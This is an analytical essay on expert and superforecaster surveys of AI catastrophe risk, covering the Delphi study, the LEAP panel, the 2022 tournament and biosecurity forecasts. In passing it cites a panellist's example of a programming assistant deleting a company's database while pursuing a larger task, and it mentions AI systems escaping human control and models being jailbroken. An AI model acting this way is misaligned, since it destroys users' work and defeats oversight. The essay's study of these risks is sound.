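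### Where the panel agreed

Saeri and colleagues applied their test of consensus to experts' five-point ratings of how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. To pass, a rating needed 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% on the median itself. The supplementary material gives the second figure as 50%, so the exact test is uncertain. The team did not apply the test to the probabilities of catastrophe because they thought such thresholds unsuitable for answers in which each expert spreads 100 points over several levels.

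By this test, the panel agreed that people who use AI, and members of the public affected by it, are highly or extremely vulnerable to most of the risks. It rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. For most risks, it agreed that developers of general-purpose AI bear the main responsibility, and it gave similarly high responsibility ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

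Some experts strongly dissented. One compared AI to a knife and argued that holding the manufacturer responsible for stabbings would only lead to blunt knives. Another thought that holding regulators responsible for AI fraud was like blaming judges for crime.

Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. Where the median vulnerability rating was "extremely", 81% of the combinations of group and risk met the test, compared with 14% where it was "moderately". Part of this gap is arithmetic. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half the experts answered 5, so the requirement about the median is automatically met or nearly met, while a median of 3 is possible even if only a few experts answered 3. But the 90% requirement is harder to meet with a median of 5, because only answers of 4 or 5 count towards it, whereas answers from 2 to 4 count with a median of 3. Most of the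 "extremely" ratings still met it, so the agreement on them was probably real.

Experts also judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) presents this as AI being a "severe threat" to those sectors. However, the study defined vulnerability as how exposed a sector is and how badly it would suffer if the hazard occurred, so a sector can be rated extremely vulnerable to a hazard that will probably never occur.

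The label may also partly explain why nearly all panellists agreed that hotels, restaurants and similar services are among the least vulnerable sectors. The category included religious and civic organisations. One panellist rated its vulnerability higher for that reason, citing a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed the data of more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

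The experts agreed much less on which risks were most concerning. All 272 saw the full list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the most popular choice received only about twice the share expected by chance.

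The two rankings also differed in places. People's overreliance on AI came 20th for severity but eighth among the top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may pay more attention to risks outside their specialism when they see the whole list, or that they care about harms the severity scale does not capture well.

### What changed between rounds

Several experts changed their minds after reading other people's comments. One raised their ratings for competitive dynamics after deciding that many of the worst scenarios begin with companies cutting corners under pressure. Another moved the education sector from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to risks from interacting AI systems, after thinking about how many schools use AI tutors and grading tools. Others kept their estimates, including an expert on overreliance who wondered whether people were lowering the probability for the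 mitigation scenario by 5 or 10 points just because those are round numbers.

The published comments do not show how common such changes were, because the researchers selected only three to five for each risk. From October onwards, experts found their earlier answers already filled in, so those who left a rating unchanged may have reconsidered it and still agreed, or may have just clicked past it.

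In an example on severity from the supplementary material, experts saw an AI-generated summary of their colleagues' comments, with the full comments underneath. For misalignment, the summary contrasted people who expected AI systems to carry out long cyberattacks by 2030 with people who thought that AI has no goals of its own. One panellist disagreed with the latter view, arguing that a programming assistant that deletes a company's database while carrying out a larger task is already pursuing a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, whether or not it has anything like human intentions. Experts can discover through such an exchange that they mean different things by "goal", but they can't use it to settle how often an AI system will cause a catastrophe in the next five years.

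### Deaths, dollars and democracy on one scale

Saeri and colleagues needed a common measure of harm to rank 24 such different risks. Asking about each of the ten areas separately would have meant distributing 100 points up to 480 times, ten for each of 24 risks in two scenarios. They adapted their single scale from existing frameworks and tested it on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in. They acknowledge that entries at the same level may not be equally bad.

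Some of the deaths and financial losses that the study ranks together are clearly not equivalent. At the top of the "substantial" level, 99 deaths rank with a loss of $100 million, or about $1 million per death. At the top of the "severe" level, a million deaths rank with a loss of $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, a million deaths would equal a loss of more than $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold for catastrophe.

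The comparisons with harms to democracy are stranger still. Election interference, such as foreign agents tilting a national election, ranks with a loss of between $10,000 and $1 million, which is about the damage from a house fire. An authoritarian takeover ranks with a disaster that kills a few hundred people, although it could imprison or impoverish millions. People who care about both lives and political freedom will disagree about the rate at which to trade one for the other. Fixing the rate in advance ensures that everyone answers the same question, but the ranking then depends on the rate. If a national takeover had counted as catastrophic, for example, the figure for power centralisation would probably have been higher.

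According to MIT FutureTech, when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic in ten ways, some of them much easier than others. The example for catastrophic infrastructure damage is "multiple countries without power", and the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal would fit it even though it lasted less than a day. But the full description, "continental to global infrastructure collapse", suggests something far worse, so two experts could read the same entry very differently.

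A 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is weak evidence about the chance of mass deaths, because most events that cost $100 billion would kill far fewer than a million people.

### How low is $100 billion?

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion during testing because some of the harms on their list, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion every year. They also note that earlier work on global catastrophic risk tends to start at $100 billion or more. But Bostrom and Ćirković's cut-off was $10 trillion, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of annual world output. The change also left no place on the scale for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and one panellist asked where to put them.

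The threshold for catastrophe is lower still if experts add up losses over all five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as an event, which suggests a single disaster, but the study asked only how likely each level of harm was over the period. In comments on both fraud and cyberattacks, experts divided $100 billion by five to get a threshold of $20 billion a year, and argued that losses involving AI had already passed it. On that reading, online crime would be catastrophic if it continued at its present level until 2030.

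Unemployment can reach the threshold in the same way. One panellist calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would be catastrophic on this scale. The panellist thought this could easily happen in a future where people were better off overall. By contrast, an expert on privacy reserved "catastrophic" for rare cases in which someone linked data from several sectors and exploited it over a long period.

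Adding up ordinary losses changes what the results mean. Road crashes kill more than a million people worldwide every year, so on the same reading cars would have a 100% chance of causing a catastrophe. Few people picture that harm, terrible as it is, when they hear of a catastrophic risk. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that nuclear power and aviation would never be allowed to run risks as high as 10%. The comparison is fair if the experts were thinking of sudden disasters, but much weaker if a large share of the 10% reflects fraud and lost wages that build up year after year.

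It is also unclear how much of the harm AI has to cause for it to count. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Vasco Grilo asked in a comment how different the probabilities would be if the question had covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI might not have increased the dangers and might only be associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything.

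The objection is sound for harms with a long history. Suppose criminals would steal $150 billion over five years without AI and $160 billion with it, using AI in most of their crimes. An expert could say that catastrophic harm from AI fraud is almost certain, although AI would cause only $10 billion of the losses. A panellist had raised the same problem during the study with the example of a medical formula that underestimates how badly some patients need a kidney transplant. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance might not cover, it is hard to say how many deaths the formula causes. Grilo's objection is weaker for new dangers, such as AI systems that escape human control, because almost none of that risk would exist without AI.

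### How far apart the experts were

Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply on how many points to assign to catastrophe, even though the expected severity of a typical risk was around "substantial". They disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical base rates, than about risks with a record of past losses, such as cybercrime.

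The confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of how much the experts' answers varied. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks is 12.4 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. If between 66 and 84 experts answered, the standard deviation of their answers was between 26 and 29 points. That is larger than the mean of 21%, and since nobody could answer below zero, some experts must have given very high probabilities. For example, if three quarters of the experts had said 5% and one quarter had said 69%, the mean and spread would be about the same. The real answers were surely more varied than that, but the typical expert probably gave a figure well below 21%.

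The mean may still be the better guide to action, but the spread affects how to describe the result. Axios wrote that "the experts said" 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. For some of those risks, most of the experts who rated them may well have given less than 10%.

The answer format may also have raised low probabilities. An expert with no idea what to expect might spread 100 points evenly over five levels, giving catastrophe 20%, close to the highest means in the study. Someone who considers catastrophe very unlikely may still give it a few points to avoid ruling it out. An expert on toxic content called catastrophe unlikely within five years but kept a small probability for it because the world is so interconnected and AI tools are improving so fast. Experts could use fractions of a point, and at least one did. Still, catastrophe received at least 5% for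 all 24 risks, including toxic content, which seems to reflect caution about writing zero more than 24 separate judgements that happen to agree.

### Specialists and self-selection

The team invited 826 people, either directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them took part. Most of the other 109 panellists, who made up 40% of the panel, probably came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks are likely to take those risks seriously, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more worried than experts in general.

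Letting people rate only the risks they know could increase the effect. A cyberweapons specialist, for example, knows more about how attacks work than almost anyone, but may have chosen the field out of fear of them. The top-concerns question is a partial check, since everyone could choose from all 24 risks. Power centralisation, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks came near the top there too, so specialists' alarm about their own subjects is unlikely to explain the whole ranking, though it could still have raised all the probabilities.

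Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists to proven forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart requires detailed knowledge. They concede that forecasters might have given better-calibrated probabilities, meaning ones closer to how often such events happen. They defend their own figures as broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. With an error that large, a risk to which the panel gave a mean probability of 21% could have a true probability of about 2%.

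## Forecasts by expert panels and how accurate they have been

The Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists and superforecasters the same questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so it doesn't have to choose between the two groups as Saeri and colleagues did. The institute found its experts by listing people whom policymakers might consult about AI. According to Murphy and colleagues, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public had completed at least one survey by autumn 2025.

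Of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited, 60 joined. Only 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on the lists (7%) took part, and most of the other 59 experts probably came on a colleague's recommendation. Experts receive about $167 per survey and superforecasters $83, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and the best written explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster spent 90, while AI Impacts asked its respondents for about 15 minutes.

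People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of the experts who responded but only 14% of those on the original lists. Staff of leading AI companies made up 8% of those who responded, compared with 18% of those on the lists. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for such gaps, and found that this barely changed the results. However, they checked this on the first three surveys, which mostly asked what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Ties to effective altruism may well make more difference to forecasts of catastrophe.

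### The panel's forecasts of harm

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about major risks in its ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event does happen, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031.

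Panellists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. AI-assisted or autonomous military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. The 62% is therefore mainly a forecast of serious accidents and attacks, only some of which would be grave harms.

The institute also asked about a global catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panellists gave one forecast assuming slow AI progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and another assuming rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' forecasts without either assumption.

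| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The forecast risk is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times higher for 2030. For a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, the median expert gave a 4.2% chance by 2050 and 10% by 2100, or 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some panellists thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of disaster that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others thought dangers unrelated to AI were also large risks.

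The democracy index that the institute uses now classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects that number to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance of four or more, which would mean at least two of the other eight, all democracies today, becoming authoritarian, and a 5% chance of five or more. If all eight faced equal and independent risks, a 25% chance of losing at least two would require a risk of about 12% for each, which would also give about a 6% chance of losing at least three. The panel's two answers are therefore consistent with independent risks, but the risks are unlikely to be independent for eight democracies with access to the same surveillance tools.

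The cybercrime forecasts are for losses that victims report to the FBI, which came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure.

| Median expert forecast of reported losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AI progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

In the rapid case, experts also gave a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in 2031. Many expected deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. Those with the highest forecasts argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because old computer systems and human habits are slow to change.

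The panel also gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this as a yes, because Anthropic had already released the models. Clear resolution criteria let the institute score such forecasts, but they can also exclude events very close to what the panellists had in mind.

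### What a conditional forecast shows about cause

Some of the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts may come from other differences between the two scenarios rather than from faster progress itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how a Democratic victory in the next American election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A weakening economy could make both more likely, even if neither affected the other.

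Regulation could play the same role in forecasts about AI. Suppose that weak and strict regulation are equally likely. Under weak regulation, progress has a 60% chance of being rapid, and the risk of catastrophe is 6%. Under strict regulation, progress has a 20% chance of being rapid, and the risk is 1%. The speed of progress does not affect the risk in either case. The chance of catastrophe is still higher given rapid progress (4.75%) than given slow progress (about 2.7%), because rapid progress is evidence that regulation is weak.

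Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, though some expected smaller disasters to bring in protective laws before a tenth of humanity could die. Much of the fivefold gap therefore probably reflects a belief that faster progress itself raises the risk. The cybercrime forecasts suggest that this belief doesn't explain the whole gap. Experts forecast 24% higher losses in 2026 if progress is rapid by 2030, although they answered when 2026 was almost half over. Some of them may have treated rapid progress by 2030 as a clue to how capable criminals' tools already were.

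The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. A government that slowed AI down by law might therefore not cut the risk by 2050 from 5% to 1%. The panellists may have imagined progress being slowed by a technical obstacle that affects every country, whereas a national law would leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

### Why the Delphi panel's figures are higher

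LEAP's forecasts look low beside those of the Delphi study. They imply a 15.5% chance of a harm event by 2031 (a 62% chance of one by 2050, multiplied by a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031). In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues report a mean of 21.5% by 2030 for dangerous capabilities alone, one of 24 risks, and their threshold for deaths was a million, compared with LEAP's 50. Any single event that passed the Delphi study's threshold for deaths or money would also pass LEAP's, so LEAP's figure should be the higher of the two.

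One reason for the difference is that the Delphi figure is a mean, which a few high answers probably pulled up, while LEAP's figures are medians. This could explain the whole difference even if the two panels are equally worried.

The Delphi panel also counted more kinds of harm as "catastrophic", including harms to democracy. Some of its members added up losses over five years, while LEAP asked about a single event, and this difference matters a lot for cybercrime. If LEAP's forecasts for slow progress are right and losses change evenly between the years given, victims will report about $170 billion in losses to the FBI from 2026 to 2030. That would be a catastrophe to someone adding up losses, but not to someone looking for a single disaster. Rapid progress would add about $70 billion, so most of the total would occur even if progress were slow.

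Sampling may also contribute, though both panels probably contain a larger share of worried people than the professions they come from. The answer formats differed too, since LEAP panellists could write down a low number, while each Delphi panellist had to spread 100 points over five levels of harm.

The 15.5% is only a rough guide, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. For example, three imaginary experts might give 30%, 62% and 90% for an event by 2050, and 10%, 25% and 50% for the share of that chance falling before 2031. The medians are 62% and 25% however the answers are paired, but the median chance of an event before 2031 depends on the pairing. If the pairs are 30% and 25%, 62% and 10%, and 90% and 50%, the experts' chances of an early event are 7.5%, 6.2% and 45%, with a median of 7.5%. If the pairs are 30% and 10%, 62% and 50%, and 90% and 25%,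 the median is 22.5%. The true median for LEAP could be above or below the Delphi figure.

### The twenty-year outlook

Most experts on the panel expect AI to be good for the United States overall, despite the high chance of serious accidents. In the eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the country over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public. Nearly three quarters of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, while 68.4% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

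The public was thus less hopeful about AI than the experts but also thought a major harm event less likely. Members of the public generally expect less from AI than experts do, so they have less reason to predict either cures or catastrophes, while experts can expect both. The next survey dealt with benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that panellists foresaw a ten-year rise in life expectancy if AI progressed rapidly, a gain that an accident killing several hundred people would barely reduce.

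### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2026, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about the smaller harm event, though they had disagreed sharply about catastrophe four years earlier. The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their answers. The tournament ended on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

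Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the institute, gives medians for about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Catastrophe had the same definition as in LEAP, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Median forecast in 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
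| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Subtracting each group's forecast for extinction from its forecast for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of the risk of a disaster with survivors. By 2100, this risk is about 9% for the AI experts and 1.75% for the superforecasters, at least three quarters of each group's total for catastrophe. Part of it would still be existential, since the survivors might never regain control of their future.

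The groups also disagreed less about such disasters than about extinction. The experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction by 2100, and about five times theirs for disasters with survivors. Some of the arguments against extinction are weak when applied to a smaller catastrophe. For example, several forecasters doubted that an AI system would make the effort to kill the millions of people who live in remote places, but it could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching them. Other arguments applied to both. The sceptics expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems, while the worried side answered that companies and governments would hand over control because AI was so much more efficient.

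For 2050 and 2100, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The people who predicted this best tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts, but this group was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they are right about AI.

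In four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, neither side changed the other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The format may be part of the reason. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describe hastily written notes, waits of a week or more for replies, and teammates they knew only by username. Another commenter says that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap between the groups may be due as much to who took part as to expertise.

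Commenters also pointed to a separate test on the public, which cast doubt on how well anyone can state a very small probability. Estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. Even a much smaller effect would matter for figures such as LEAP's 0.08%. Panellists answering in percentages may treat 0.1% as almost nothing, and might give a far lower figure if asked to fill in "1 in ___".

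LEAP's experts gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, less than half of what the AI experts gave in 2022. The 2022 figures come from about 30 AI specialists, many of whom probably joined the tournament because they were interested in existential risk, while LEAP has a broader panel that includes economists and policy researchers. Because the panels differ, the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

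### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and a fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

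| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, a small fraction of either group's forecast. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but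 less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general expectation that technology moves fast.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

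A rule that predicts no change does well when most questions concern rare events or slow trends. It is no use for forecasting grave harms, because it will be right every year until the disaster happens. A forecaster can likewise build an excellent record by giving low probabilities to everything unusual.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would help identify whose long-run forecasts to trust. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. People who feared AI had not proved more or less accurate than other forecasters. With only 38 questions and most outcomes from the first three years, the test could have missed a modest relationship. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

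### AI progress since LEAP began

Some developments in AI have already been surprising in light of LEAP's own forecasts of AI abilities. In the second wave, from 18 August to 15 September 2025, the institute asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematics problems at the time. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median forecast among 277 experts was a 60% chance by 2040, although a quarter of them gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%.

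It happened within a year, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. The problem concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. Mathematicians dispute who deserves credit for the method, but the forecasting question required only substantial help from AI.

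The event doesn't make 60% a bad forecast, since most experts had said it would probably happen. Their timing was much less accurate. A 60% chance by the end of 2040 works out to about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and anyone who expected AI to improve gradually would have given the first year less than that.

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question about a benchmark of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that this was five of the 15 problems, so two more correct answers were worth 13 percentage points. The forecast was still about five years too slow, but the small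 number of problems makes the error look larger than it was.

In the eighth wave of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the length of software task that the best AI model completes 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this length in hours of skilled human work. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

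These examples are a biased sample of LEAP's forecasts. If an expert predicts a score of 33% for 2030, an AI could exceed that score at any time before then, but we can't know that the prediction was too high until the end of 2030. Early results will therefore make forecasters seem to underestimate AI even if they overestimate it just as often. The 2022 tournament is stronger evidence that experts have underestimated AI, because most of its resolved questions had fixed dates that have now passed.

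Panellists have slightly raised their estimates of AI's future importance. The institute twice asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

People who expected faster progress have sometimes been more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 readers of the website AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close. For example, they predicted 40% on a test of very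 hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. Their largest error was on a test of cybersecurity skills, where they predicted 62% and the best model scored 82%.

### From capabilities to harm

The same 421 forecasters did less well on AI's effects in the world. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. The question closest to grave harm was whether OpenAI would raise its assessment of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. Many forecasters had doubted that models could give much help to people with only basic training. The rating can rise without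 anyone having been harmed, because it describes what a model could help someone do.

A capable model could cause a million deaths only if someone misused it or put it in charge of something important, and the defences failed. Forecasters can therefore predict a model's capabilities correctly and still be wrong about the harm that follows. The most and least worried participants in the 2022 tournament agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If both groups expect similar progress over the next few years, observing that progress won't settle which group is right about the danger.

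Faster progress than expected should still change forecasts of harm, because the panel thinks rapid progress is more dangerous. LEAP's conditional forecasts indicate roughly how much. An expert with the median views who became certain of rapid progress would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 5%. In 2022, the AI experts' estimate for 2050 was almost seven times the superforecasters'. Even a large mistake about speed would therefore explain less than half of that gap.

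Forecasts of very rare events are almost impossible to score meaningfully. If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, someone who gave it 0.3% will have a Brier score of 0.000009 and someone who gave it 5% will have 0.0025. Both scores are close to perfect, though the second forecaster thought a catastrophe about 17 times more likely. Researchers can test calibration only by collecting many forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Overall, the forecasts matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. There is no such record for checking forecasts of AI catastrophes.

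AI models now make these forecasts too, and theirs are higher. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models the catastrophe question. Their median forecast was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are more than double the LEAP experts'. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Two months earlier, a model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test. Alexander notes that researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to less traditional questions. The models' training data also includes earlier human arguments and forecasts about AI risk, so their answers are not independent of expert opinion.

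Some of LEAP's forecasts of harm will be easier to check. When the FBI publishes its figure for cybercrime losses in 2026, the institute can compare it with the medians of $25 billion and $31 billion. A figure near either one would be the first real evidence of how well the panel predicts harm from AI, though for a kind of harm with a long record. The institute will not know until 2030 which of the two forecasts applied, and it can never score the forecasts for the scenario that did not happen.

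## What specialists in biosecurity, economics, world politics and misinformation expect

People who study epidemics, labour markets or diplomacy usually know less about AI than AI researchers do, but they are better placed to judge how the rest of the world will respond to it. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 record what these specialists expect.

### Biosecurity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and laboratory biology and 22 top generalist forecasters. Each estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revisited that estimate for 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached some level of biological skill by early 2026. They also estimated how much safeguards would help.

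| Assumption | Median expert estimate of the risk in 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but two safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard is to keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The other is to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The median expert estimated that the two together would remove about 90% of the added risk. The first safeguard would do little about capable models already released for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

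These yearly risks add up. If the risk stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic from 2027 through 2050 would be about 7%. At 1.5% a year, it would be about 30%.

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the listed abilities between 2030 and 2040. In April 2025, only months after they answered, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists on the problem-solving test. AI had probably reached another of the abilities too.

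By their own conditional forecasts, the experts should then have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% towards 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters some time after August 2025, the median was again 0.3%, even though the question also covered outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). These were not the same respondents, and some may not have heard about the test result. Others may have decided that a written test matters less than it seemed to before AI passed it. The 1.5% may also have included more than the effect of passing the test, since a world in which AI passed it by early 2026 would probably have much stronger AI by 2028.

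The answers that Parry and colleagues collected varied very widely around the median. The middle half ran from 0.005% (1 in 20,000) to 1% (1 in 100), with a quarter of the group below that range and a quarter above it. People at the two ends of the range would give very different advice on how much to spend on prevention.

Parry and colleagues also tested how forecasters reacted to better evidence. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, had randomly assigned 153 novices in an eight-week laboratory trial to use either the internet alone or LLMs as well. Before the results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group to complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, or four people and five if the groups were about the same size.

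The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters' were the most accurate, with medians of 16% and 8%. The study included only 17 virologists, so the difference could be due to chance. Experienced virologists may also forget how difficult basic laboratory work is for a beginner.

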